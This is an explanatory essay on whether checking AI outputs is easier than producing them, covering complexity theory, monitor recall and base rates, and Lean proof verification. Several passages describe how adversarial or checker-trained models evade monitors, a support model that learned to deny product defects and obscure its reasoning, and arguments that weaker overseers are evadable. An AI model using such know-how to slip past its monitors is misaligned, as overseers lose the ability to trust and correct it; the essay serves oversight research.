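# When Checking an AI Output Is Easier Than Producing It: Hallucination, Jailbreak Compliance, Code Backdoors, Persuasion and Data Leakage

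## What "easier to check than to produce" means

Many plans for controlling advanced AI systems have a model or a person check what another model writes or does before anyone relies on it. These plans usually assume that checking an output is easier than producing it, so a small, cheap checker can oversee a larger, more capable system. This assumption holds for some tasks but not others. It matters most where a missed fault does harm, as with false statements, help with crimes, sabotaged code, manipulation and leaked private data.

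A sudoku is easier to check than to solve. Solving a hard one can take an hour, but anyone can check the finished grid by making sure that no digit repeats in any of the nine rows, nine columns or nine boxes. This is much less true of commissioned software. A comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, an essay on whether people can safely delegate work to AI, describes a contractor who sends back a big chunk of C code. The client wants to know whether the code does what they asked for and whether it has security holes. Formal verification tools, which prove mathematically that a program meets a written specification, are meant to answer both questions. But writing the specification can take as much work as writing the program, and a security expert would still be suspicious of the tool's assumptions.

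In both cases, a producer (a model or person) generates an output, and a checker (a model, program or person) judges whether the output has a given property. Many papers call the checker a verifier. A monitor is a checker that runs while a system is in use and can flag or block what the system does. The generation-verification gap is the difference in difficulty between producing an output with some property and judging whether a given output has it.

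Much of the contrast between the grid and the code comes from the kind of claim being checked. One example is enough to prove "This code has a flaw", which is an existence claim, while "No input makes this code misbehave" is a universal claim and must hold for every input. The sudoku checker also tests a universal claim, but it covers only 27 short lists. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, about 3.4 × 10^38, which is too many to try.

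A witness is extra information that makes a claim quick to check, such as a source passage, a proof, or an input on which the code fails. A small model with a witness can check more accurately than a much larger model without one. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had models grade answers to hard mathematics problems. A model with 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), given the reference answer, agreed with the true grades at 0.97, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A model with 671 billion parameters reached 0.72 without the reference answer and 0.98 with it. People overseeing new work often have no reference answer to give the model.

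### Four senses of "easier"

People who say checking is easier than producing may mean that checking takes less computation, that a model can learn it from fewer examples, that a less capable model can do it, or that the same model does it more accurately. The evidence for each claim is different.

The computational gap between checking and producing an answer depends on the problem, whichever model tackles it. As sudoku grids grow, the time to check a filled grid grows modestly, while the time known methods need to solve one grows exponentially in the worst case. Whether such a clear gap exists in general is disputed, as the next section discusses.

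In a controlled test reported in *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on sentences stating invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to tell the right answer from a wrong one before they could supply the right answer themselves. For a while, they could recognize it well above chance but could hardly supply it at all. However, when the researchers retrained the models on a changed answer, the models gave the new answer when asked for it but accepted both the new and the old one when asked to check.

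*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual argument for why a checker would need fewer training examples than a producer. If the rule that separates good outputs from bad is simpler than the procedure for producing good ones, a learner has fewer candidate rules to choose among and needs fewer examples to find the right one. The paper also points out that developers commonly build the checker and producer on the same kind of network, which gives both the same number of candidates, so the argument works only if training favours simple rules. Several lines of research suggest that training does favour them.

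Theory does not guarantee that checking is easier than producing. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) treats a special case in which each problem has a single accepted proof and each step has few possible continuations. In that case, an efficient step-by-step checker yields an efficient producer, which can try every continuation and keep the one the checker accepts. For a different problem, Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis (2026) prove in *PAC Learning to Sample* that if a certain kind of digital signature is secure, there are families of sets whose members a program can efficiently learn to recognise, but no efficient program can learn to generate with the right frequencies. The obstacle is computing time. With unlimited time, a program could learn to generate the members from a number of examples that depends on how rich the family is, much as the number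 needed for recognising them does. The result therefore supports the claim that checking needs less computation, but neither supports nor weakens the claim that it needs fewer examples.

Swamy and colleagues also tested a less capable checker. One model wrote many candidate summaries of a text, and another model, the checker, picked the best. A checker much smaller than the writing model did about as well as one of equal size, and a much larger checker brought no visible gain. Short summaries are an easy test, and the results may well differ for long programs.

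*Hard2Verify* (2025) compared how well three models solved difficult mathematics problems with how well they checked their own solutions, using human annotators' marks for every step. On all but a few problems, each model's verdicts matched the annotators' more often than its steps were correct. A model that approved every step would match the annotators exactly as often as its steps were correct, so a higher score requires telling some correct steps from incorrect ones. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found an extreme case. They trained a model with a billion parameters to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes that visit every point of a network exactly once. On new networks, it ranked a valid route above an invalid one 99.3% of the time but could not write out a single correct route.

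Sudoku shows how the senses come apart. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave the open models of the time 288 puzzles on a four-by-four grid. For each puzzle a model wrote 128 answers and then judged every one of them, and the researchers measured how much accuracy rose when they kept only the answers that passed. Write J(f) for the average accuracy of producer f, and f_g for the same producer once checker g has filtered its answers. Then

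gap(f, g) = J(f_g) − J(f).

Here f and g were the same model. For Qwen-2 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, the gap was below a tenth of a percentage point, and slightly negative for two of the three. The model with 72 billion parameters went from 8.8% to 25.8%. The check required very little computation, but three of the four models could not use it. Song and colleagues suspect that the smaller models' training data included plenty of checked mathematics but very little checked sudoku.

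In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine kinds of task. Models could gain more from checking answers in Sudoku, logic and mathematics than in factual recall, where judging an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. But the strongest models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers, perhaps because they already check their work while solving. Signs of self-checking appeared in 96% of solutions from the newer Qwen3 models, compared with 1–2% for two older families.

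Some researchers use "generation-verification gap" in the opposite sense to Song and colleagues, for whom a wide gap is good for oversight. *Weaver*, by Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen, uses the phrase to mean a shortfall in checking, so a wide gap is bad for oversight. In its example, a 70-billion-parameter model gave the right answer at least once in 100 tries on 82.8% of a set of PhD-level science questions, but a majority vote among its answers was right on only 45.5%. Luck probably inflates the first figure, since the questions are multiple choice and an 8-billion-parameter model scored 95.2% by the same count.

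### "Easier" and "easy"

"Checking is easier than producing" compares the difficulty of two tasks. Oversight needs the stronger claim that checking is easy, meaning that a particular checker can do it well enough with the time and information it has. If writing a secure program takes a year and auditing it takes four months, checking is easier than producing, but a monitor that has a few seconds still cannot audit the program.

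Arguments about AI often slide between the claim that checking an output is easier than producing it and the stronger claim that checking is easy. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* attributes the stronger claim to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and disputes it using the example of household goods. It argues that researching any object in your house in depth will usually reveal a flaw that you never noticed and would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice. This is some evidence against "easy", though it rests on one person's impressions, and a commenter reported mostly discovering unsuspected merits in popular products. It does little to undermine "easier", because a buyer who overlooks a fault in a refrigerator would have a much harder time building a better one.

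Another reply in the same discussion gives a reason why checking is not always easier than producing. A producer can stick to methods it understands, while a checker has to deal with whatever the output contains. That is why programmers sometimes prefer writing their own code to reviewing a stranger's.

Oversight can also succeed when an output is as easy to produce as to check. For example, writing a credit card number into a message is trivial, but a simple program that detects the number is still useful.

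### Accidental and adversarial producers

A model that errs by accident makes mistakes where it lacks knowledge. If a checker catches nine in ten of those mistakes on a fair test, it should catch roughly nine in ten in later use. An adversarial producer is one whose outputs are selected, by intent or by training, to get past the checker. The test result is a much weaker guide to how the checker will perform against such a producer, because the faults in its outputs will tend to be the kind the checker misses.

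Training against a checker can turn an accidental producer into an adversarial one, even without malice. If developers reward a model for outputs that a checker approves, they reward both real improvements and faults the checker misses, so training strengthens both. A central risk in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a study of training with a lie detector in the loop, is that the model may learn to deceive in ways the detector misses. The study found this more likely when the detector had learned from prompts unlike those of the task, or from answers that a different model had written.

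Training can also make a model easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) starts with a customer-support model that had learned to deny product defects. Its written reasoning had also become harder for a monitor to follow, even though its training had put no direct pressure on that reasoning. Further training aimed at monitorability reversed much of the change.

### Recall, false-positive rate and base rate

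Recall is the share of harmful outputs that a checker flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. The base rate is the share of all outputs that are harmful, and it depends on the producer and its users, not on the checker.

The customer-support model shows how recall and base rate combine. At first, the model denied the defect in 55.6% of the conversations where there was one, and the monitor's recall on those denials was 39.5%. The monitor therefore missed a lie in about 34 of every 100 such conversations (55.6% × 60.5%). After the further training, the model denied the defect in 24.5% of them and recall was 93.1%, so the monitor missed a lie in fewer than 2 of every 100.

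High recall alone doesn't show that a monitor is any good, since a monitor that flags everything has a recall of 100%. Accuracy can also mislead. If one output in ten is harmful, a monitor that never flags anything is right 90% of the time. Davidson and colleagues therefore subtract the score of this kind of do-nothing strategy before they credit a checker with any skill. When harm is rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than true ones.

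Papers also differ in what they call a "positive". Lu and colleagues use "false positive" for a wrong answer that the checker accepts. In the terms above, that is a miss, which lowers recall.

### Five questions and the price of asking them

Each of the five harms puts a yes-or-no question to the checker.

- Hallucination: does the output state something untrue or, in what researchers call grounded checking, something that a supplied document does not support?
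- Jailbreak compliance: has the model given harmful help that it should have refused, after a user worded the request to get round its safety training?
- Code backdoors: does the code contain a hidden function that someone put there on purpose to make it misbehave under chosen conditions?
- Persuasion: does the text try to change someone's mind by manipulation, such as deceit or pressure on a weakness, when it could have given reasons?
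- Data leakage: does the output reveal information that its recipient has no right to see?

A checker can answer "yes" after finding one instance but has to check the whole output before answering "no". Some of the questions also depend on facts that the output does not contain, such as what is true in the world or who is allowed to read a given record.

Laboratories have reason to want checkers that are cheaper to run than the models they monitor. A monitor has to read all the traffic, most of it harmless, so one that cost as much to run as the model could nearly double the bill, and it would slow every reply. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, work out how to combine a cheap, noisy check with an expensive, trusted one, such as inspection by a person. The cheap check gives each output a score from 0 to 1. The system rejects outputs with low scores,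 accepts those with high scores, and sends the rest to the expensive check. The best policy has this two-threshold form if the scores are calibrated, meaning that outputs scored 0.8 are correct 80% of the time.

Calibration alone, however, does not reduce the computation needed for checking. A checker that gave every output the same average score would be perfectly calibrated but could not tell one output from another. The reduction depends on how often the lightweight check is confident, and it can be very large. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a checker with 400 million parameters to imitate an ensemble of more than 30 models. It kept up to 98.7% of the ensemble's accuracy and used 99.97% less computation.

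Even ignoring cost, there are few options for the checker. Nobody has a stronger model to check the strongest one. Having a model check itself works poorly, since Lu and colleagues found that checkers, especially strong ones, are more likely to accept a wrong answer when they or a closely related model wrote it. That leaves smaller models, older models, or models from another developer. Song and colleagues found that a given checker helped less as the producer became more capable, because the remaining errors were harder to detect. They also found that a small model could not be relied on to help at all when checking a larger one.

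## What complexity theory says about checking and producing

The main theoretical argument that checking is easier than producing comes from computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how fast the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. Many problems have solutions that are quick to check but, as far as anyone knows, slow to find. For some other problems, checking is harder than producing. Which task is harder depends on what the checker has to establish and what the producer hands over.

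### P, NP and coNP

Complexity theorists count a method as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size n, such as n² or n³. For an input of size 100, n³ is a million steps, while 2ⁿ, which grows exponentially, is about 10³⁰. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some method answers in polynomial time. NP (nondeterministic polynomial time) is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short witness that a program can check in polynomial time.

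Deciding whether a network has a Hamiltonian cycle, a closed route that visits every point once, is a problem in NP. Razin and colleagues' model could recognise such routes but not write them out. For example, suppose six towns, A to F, are joined by nine roads: AB, AD, AF, CB, CD, CF, EB, ED and EF. If someone proposes the route A–D–C–B–E–F–A, the checker confirms that it visits every town once and then looks up its six roads: AD, DC, CB, BE, EF and FA. All six exist, so the network has a Hamiltonian cycle. A route that began A–C would fail at once, because no road joins those towns. With a hundred towns, the check would take about a hundred look-ups.

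Without a proposed route, somebody has to search for one. There are only 60 closed routes through six towns, but about 6 × 10¹⁶ through twenty. A computer that tried a billion routes a second would need almost two years to try them all. Faster methods exist, but on the hardest networks the time every known method takes still grows exponentially with the number of towns.

Adding a seventh town, G, with roads only to B, D and F gives a network with no Hamiltonian cycle. Every road joins one of A, C, E and G to one of B, D and F, so a closed route would have to alternate between a group of four and a group of three, which is impossible if it visits each town once. This proof is short, but it depends on a special feature of this network. Nobody knows a type of short proof that works for every network without a Hamiltonian cycle.

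The class coNP is like NP, except that every "no" answer, rather than every "yes", has a short witness. For example, "Is this network free of Hamiltonian cycles?" is in coNP because a single such cycle proves that the answer is no. NP problems correspond to existence claims, and coNP problems to universal claims. Most researchers expect that NP and coNP differ, in which case some true universal claims have no short witness.

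Many safety questions have the coNP form. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) proves that deciding whether a given policy, the rule by which an AI system chooses its actions, is perfectly safe is coNP-complete, which places it among the hardest problems in coNP. The proof shows that a fast safety checker could also quickly decide whether a logical formula is true for all values of its variables. The result still holds if the standard allows a tiny error rate, but only if that rate is below the smallest non-zero rate the policy could have, which amounts to allowing no errors. A looser standard is much easier to test. If a policy handles 3,000 randomly drawn inputs without a failure, the tester can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one input in a thousand, though this gives little assurance if an attacker chooses the inputs.

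Whether P and NP differ is an open question. Hamiltonian cycle is among the hardest problems in NP, and a fast method for it would yield one for every other problem in NP. Most researchers believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it since the question arose in 1971, as Maier (2026) notes in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*. On 23 November 2026, according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic each released a paper presenting an AI model's argument that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant posed in 1979. Anthropic's model also wrote a formal verification of its work. Neither paper settles whether P and NP differ.

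The NP pattern also appears in text generation. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) proves that some constraints on a text can be checked in polynomial time, although generating a text that meets them is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Even a very simple constraint can make generation hard. In an artificial case from the paper, a producer has to write a string of D zeros and ones with an even number of ones. Success also depends on how a language model treats long strings, which the producer can discover only by querying the model. Counting the ones in a 50-digit string takes 50 steps, but any method of producing the string needs at least 2^(D−1) queries on average, which is more than 500 trillion when D is 50.

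### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that people read too much into examples familiar from discussions of P and NP, such as equations whose solutions are easier to verify than to find and passwords that are easier to test than to guess. NP, by definition, contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, and it includes all of P, whose problems are also easy to solve. So P ≠ NP would imply only that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve. It would not show how many of the tasks people want to delegate to AI have easily checked solutions.

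Wentworth's counterexample concerns programs that halt, or eventually stop running. Writing one is trivial, since a program that prints a word and ends will do. But checking whether a given program halts is an undecidable problem, which means that no program can answer it correctly in every case.

Alan Turing proved by contradiction in 1936 that no program can always tell whether another program halts. Suppose that such a program, H, existed. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program would halt when given its own text. D runs forever if H predicts that the program halts, and halts if H predicts that it runs forever. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H cannot always be right. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) applies the same construction to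 a supposed universal test of whether an AI model is aligned, with an adversarial model in the place of D.

Several commenters thought the comparison unfair. In an NP problem, the producer must solve a problem someone else set. In the halting example, the producer picks the program, which is more like making up a problem to suit an answer. One commenter pointed out that if both sides face the same fixed problem, checking can never be harder than producing, because the checker can ignore the proposed solution and run the producer's method. This is correct, but it doesn't help a small monitor, which has neither the producer's method nor the computing power to run it.

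Another commenter objected that Wentworth's producer offers no evidence. If the producer had to supply a proof that the program halts, the checker could read the proof and send back any program whose proof was too hard to follow. "This program halts" is an existence claim, so a record of one completed run would also serve as a witness. But no computable formula limits how long that run might be, so the record could be far too long to read. An existence claim is therefore easy to check only if it has a short witness and the checker can obtain it.

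### The semiprime example

With semiprimes, which are products of two prime numbers, either checking or producing can be easier. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, uses them as an example of easy checking. Someone multiplies two 1,000-digit primes and asks for the factors. Checking a proposed pair takes a split second, but Cook judged finding the pair to be practically impossible.

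A commenter on Wentworth's essay used the same numbers to make the opposite point, by asking whether a number is a semiprime, the product of two primes. The producer can easily choose two primes, say 89 and 97, and multiply them to get 8,633. A checker who sees only 8,633 has to look for divisors. For a number with thousands of digits, fast tests can tell whether it is prime without finding its factors, but no publicly known method can quickly tell on an ordinary computer whether it is a semiprime. Checking becomes easy if the producer supplies the two factors, because the checker can multiply them and test each one for primality.

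The producer's advantage comes from knowing the random choices behind the output. As another commenter observed, a checker who knows the producer's method but not its N random bits may have to try all 2^N possibilities. Someone who plants a flaw in a program has the same advantage over a reviewer, because they know where the flaw is and the reviewer does not. An honest producer can give up this advantage by supplying the witness, but a saboteur has no reason to do so.

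### Can people still delegate?

The longest exchange under Wentworth's essay is about whether any of this matters to people who want to delegate work to AI. A critic of the essay defends the kind of optimism about delegation that Wentworth associates with Paul Christiano. The critic starts by arguing from everyday experience that reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, and that investigators often catch a fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it.

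The critic then compares the halting example to a request for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Building a twelve-inch pile is easy, but judging whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies is very hard and requires precise instruments and a decision about what "tall" means. The customer doesn't need to judge it, though, and can ask for a taller pile. Similarly, someone who wanted a program that halts might receive one that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic, which halts only if those axioms are inconsistent. The customer can send it back and ask for a program that more obviously halts.

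The reply in defence of the essay is that this works only when the hard cases arise by accident. An adversary would look for a program that seems obviously fine to the customer but isn't, so the customer would see no reason to send it back. To be safe, the checking procedure would have to work for every input the adversary might choose. On this view, everyday checking seems easy because it doesn't have to catch everything. Reviewers miss errors in papers, and almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one carried the death penalty.

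The critic answered that nobody would feel competent to write papers on those terms either, and that delegation needs only a "meaningful probability" of catching fraud. Whether that is enough depends on how many attempts a saboteur needs. If a checker has a 20% chance of catching each act of sabotage, independently of the others, it has an 89% chance of catching at least one of ten. But if the sabotage needs to succeed only once, a single attempt has an 80% chance of getting past the checker.

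The critic's better argument is that a reported flaw is easy to confirm. Deciding whether a large program has a security hole is extremely hard, partly because an attacker can concentrate on one spot while the defender has to cover them all. But once someone points out a hole, a reviewer can usually see it, and if the explanation is hard to follow, the person reporting it can demonstrate the attack. AI systems could point out these holes. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, similarly argues in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that people are poor at finding bugs in a large code base but would find it much easier to judge whether a bug reported by a model is real.

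The two sides also disagreed about whether some flaws are hard to recognise even after someone points them out. The critic asked for an example from software. The essay's defender replied that people would mostly fail to notice such examples, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare. The critic then proposed looking for intermediate cases, such as flaws that take ten or a hundred hours to recognise. If those were common in software, someone should have found some. The critic had also looked at entries from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write innocent-looking code that misbehaves, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone had explained them. This is a reasonable test, but the entries show what human programmers can hide, and a more capable AI system may be able to hide more.

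Another commenter pointed out that a team can fix every flaw an AI system reports and still not know whether the code is sound, because it doesn't know what the system failed to report. Nobody in the exchange answered this. Easy confirmation helps with false alarms but doesn't improve recall, which depends on whoever looks for the flaws. If an AI reviewer reports 60% of the flaws and people confirm every report correctly, the other 40% remain in the code.

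### What Rice's theorem rules out

Halting is one of many undecidable properties. Henry Gordon Rice showed in 1953 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem covers what a program does, not how its text looks, so it is still easy to check whether the text contains the word "delete", but no procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever delete a file.

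The theorem follows from the halting problem. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, illustrates this for safety. Its example is a program that first runs some other program and then calls a function that does something unsafe. The computer reaches the unsafe function only if the other program halts. A procedure that could tell for every program whether it ever does something unsafe could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

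Alfonseca and colleagues concluded that nobody can guarantee the safety of a superintelligent system, because such a system could run arbitrary programs. CSER replied that the theorem behind this argument rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, while engineers want to know about the particular program in front of them. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof, and engineers have proved an operating system correct. They can also write programs in a style that makes proofs easier and can, at least in principle, design an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary code. CSER accepted that complex programs may remain hard to predict in practice.

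*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that any overseer strictly weaker than the system it audits is "provably evadable", because the system could modify itself to break the safety rule in a way the overseer cannot see. If the overseer is another AI, someone still has to check that one. This is a serious objection to certifying a general system as safe once and for all. But the argument establishes only that an evasive modification exists for each such overseer, not that training would produce it or that the system could find it. A monitor that judges single outputs also has a narrower job than certifying the whole system.

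Strictly speaking, Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a language model of fixed size with a limit on how much it can read and write. If the model reads at most 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000, it has about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts. A computer could in principle test them all, so the question is decidable. In practice no computer ever will, because there are too many cases to search, which is the kind of difficulty that coNP problems pose. An agent that writes and runs its own programs is closer to what Rice's theorem describes.

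### Conservative checking

Conservative checking gets round these limits by accepting an output only if it belongs to a class that is easy to check, and rejecting everything else, good or bad. To check whether programs halt, one of the replies to Wentworth suggests accepting only those with no loops and no function that calls itself. Every program that passes this test halts, provided that the built-in operations it uses do too. The test takes one quick pass over the text, and an adversary can't get a program that runs forever past it by disguising the program.

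The critic's rule of sending back anything that isn't obviously fine is an informal version of this. It is weaker than a rule like "no loops", which can be checked mechanically in the program itself, because "obviously fine" depends on the reviewer's impression, which an adversary can manipulate. Much of the disagreement over delegation is about whether the property people care about has a similar mechanical test.

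Websites routinely use conservative checking. Most don't let users post raw HTML, the code behind web pages, because it can carry harmful scripts and is hard to vet. They accept a simpler format such as markdown, which covers headings, links and bold type and is much easier to make safe. Some people do need to write HTML for these sites, and the owners rely on code review and the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit to keep that code safe. The commenter who gave this example noted that code review largely assumes good intent. It is unclear what would replace the threat of dismissal for an AI system.

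A conservative checker also rejects good outputs. The no-loops test, for example, rejects a program that uses a loop to count to ten and then stops. A more permissive test could also accept loops that repeat a number of times fixed in advance, since these always end, but it would still reject many harmless programs. A conservative checker therefore has perfect recall for the property it tests, but a high false-positive rate.

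A checker that is never wrong must sometimes answer "don't know". *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) considers such a checker, which may answer "halts", "doesn't halt" or "don't know" when given a program. Someone can write a program that runs the checker on the program's own text, loops forever if the answer is "halts", and stops otherwise. Both "halts" and "doesn't halt" would then be wrong, so the checker must answer "don't know", and the program stops. A person who trusts the checker never to be wrong can follow this reasoning and conclude that the program halts, but the checker can't answer "halts" because that answer would make the program loop forever.

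The rejections matter less if the producer can try again. Suppose a checker rejects 200 of 1,000 harmless programs, and the producer can rewrite 150 of them in the simpler style that the checker accepts. The lasting loss is then 50 programs, plus the time spent rewriting. A cooperative producer that has been given the rules can use the accepted style from the start. But some tasks have no solution in that style, so the user must either go without a program or accept one that the checker cannot verify.

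### Worst cases and typical cases

Most of these results describe the worst case. P ≠ NP would mean that every method for finding Hamiltonian cycles is slow on some networks, but most networks could still be easy. In large random networks with plenty of roads, simple methods usually find a cycle quickly. Encryption needs a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, because it is useful only if a typical key is hard to break.

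The gap between producing and checking can be much smaller in practice than complexity theory suggests. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems. Where AI seems to solve such a problem, as AlphaFold does in predicting protein shapes, it has probably learned regularities in the cases that occur in nature. A producer that has learned such regularities may find solutions almost as easily as a checker confirms them.

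Results about how hard checking is need the same caution. Most programs that people write are nothing like Turing's D, and CSER points out that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. When a producer's errors are accidental, average difficulty is therefore the better guide, and experiments have to measure it. An adversarial producer chooses which cases the checker sees, so the worst case matters again, but only to the extent that the producer can find hard cases.

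### When the favourable argument applies

The argument from NP applies to a harm only if a short witness can prove what the checker is looking for and the checker has a way to get that witness. The claim "This message contains a credit card number" meets both conditions because the number is the witness and appears in the message. "This program has a security hole" meets them once someone reports the hole. "This plan contains no hidden message" does not meet them, because seeing the whole plan does little to prove that nothing is hidden in it. A producer can sometimes make a universal claim easy to check by supplying a proof, and debate between two AI systems is meant to do something similar for claims that have no short proof.

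The property also has to be precise. P, NP and coNP apply only to questions stated as computational problems, and "Is this text manipulative?" has not yet been stated that way. Even a perfect check of a precise property may not measure progress toward the goal. Maier describes a public project in which 117 AI agents worked on P versus NP and a proof-checking program tested every claim. After about twenty hours they had 457 checked lemmas (intermediate results), but these did not show that the agents were any closer to an answer. Vague goals are worse, since the checker's judgement may be consistently wrong. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, expect this to happen if AI agents take over alignment research, much of which has no clear criteria for success. They argue that the results would contain systematic errors that nobody detects, even if the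 agents did not intend to sabotage the work.

Imprecise checks are still useful when the candidates differ only by chance. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) reports a simulation in which a checker picked the best of N candidates using scores that correlated at 0.5 with true quality. With 4,096 candidates, this achieved 50.2% of the improvement possible with a perfect checker. Training a producer against such a checker is riskier. The paper cites experiments by Gao and colleagues (2023) in which a learned checker's score kept rising while true quality peaked and then fell. It argues that the only checkers that stay reliable under such training today are those based on formal rules, such as proof checkers, program execution and the rules of games.

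Finally, whoever relies on the checker must tolerate false alarms, because a conservative checker treats every doubtful case as bad. False alarms are easiest to tolerate when outputs are few and the producer can revise them, as with code that must be approved before it runs. They are much harder to tolerate when a monitor checks all of a chatbot's traffic. If one reply in 10,000 is harmful and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, it raises about 100 false alarms for every harmful reply, even if it never misses one.

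## Requiring the producer to supply evidence

A weak checker can get the witness it needs by rejecting every output that comes without one, which leaves the extra work to the producer. How much this helps depends on the kind of evidence. A program can check a formal proof without human help. When nobody can write such a proof, the checker can question the producer or have a second strong model look for faults.

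### The Riemann proof

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check step by step. Reading it at one line a second without a break would take more than six months.

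Lean's kernel, a small program that applies a fixed set of logical rules, confirms that each step follows from earlier ones. This check does not require understanding why the proof works. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), one day after the release. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code and several independently written checkers had accepted it. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one of these checkers took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads and another took 28 minutes on 80.

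Verification progressed much faster than explanation. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, offers a 265-page draft guide for human readers, but as of 22 November it still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright. On 25 November, a group at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of the formal proof that was about 76,000 lines long, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, and that also passed all of Rubinstein's checks.

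### What people still have to check

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to confirm that the statement means what they intended. This was easy for the Riemann hypothesis. In the formal statement, every complex number s at which the Riemann zeta function equals zero has real part 1/2, unless s is 1 or a negative even integer. This definition was already in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and experts had vetted it. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

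A small error can change the meaning of a formal statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. The faulty version allows a, b and c to be zero, which makes it false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement. Nobody could prove this version, so people would soon notice the error. An error that made a theorem too easy would be more dangerous, because a producer could prove the wrong statement and Lean would accept the proof.

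Some statements are also long. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills many journal articles. The definitions that give the formal statement its meaning take up about 5,600 lines of code, and according to the Xena post, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. Reading those lines is far less work than reading the proof, but only a few people are qualified to do it.

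OpenAI's mathematics release of October 2026 included some results with formal proofs and some without. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the manuscripts reported progress on 372 problems, and about 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. None of the three had Lean code. Lean would have rejected a step with the wrong sign, but without code somebody had to notice the error. Almost 400 other manuscripts also lack Lean code and still depend on expert readers.

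The manuscripts with code need some reading too. Xena found that for about 38 of 290 theorems, the code did not state the manuscript's main result. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything, but a reader who heard only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it did.

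### Errors in the proof checker

A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about a simple procedure on whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's chief architect (de Moura, 2026), traces the error to a check missing from the kernel. A week-old copy of an independent checker also accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug, already fixed in the current version. Lean's developers posted a fix for the kernel within an hour of receiving a minimal example.

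In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a post on the blog Machine Logic, the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson questions whether second checkers are worth the effort. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. De Moura's account, published two days later, gives some evidence that second checkers are worth it. An OpenAI system had searched the Lean kernel for further mistakes and found several, and the independent checker caught all of them.

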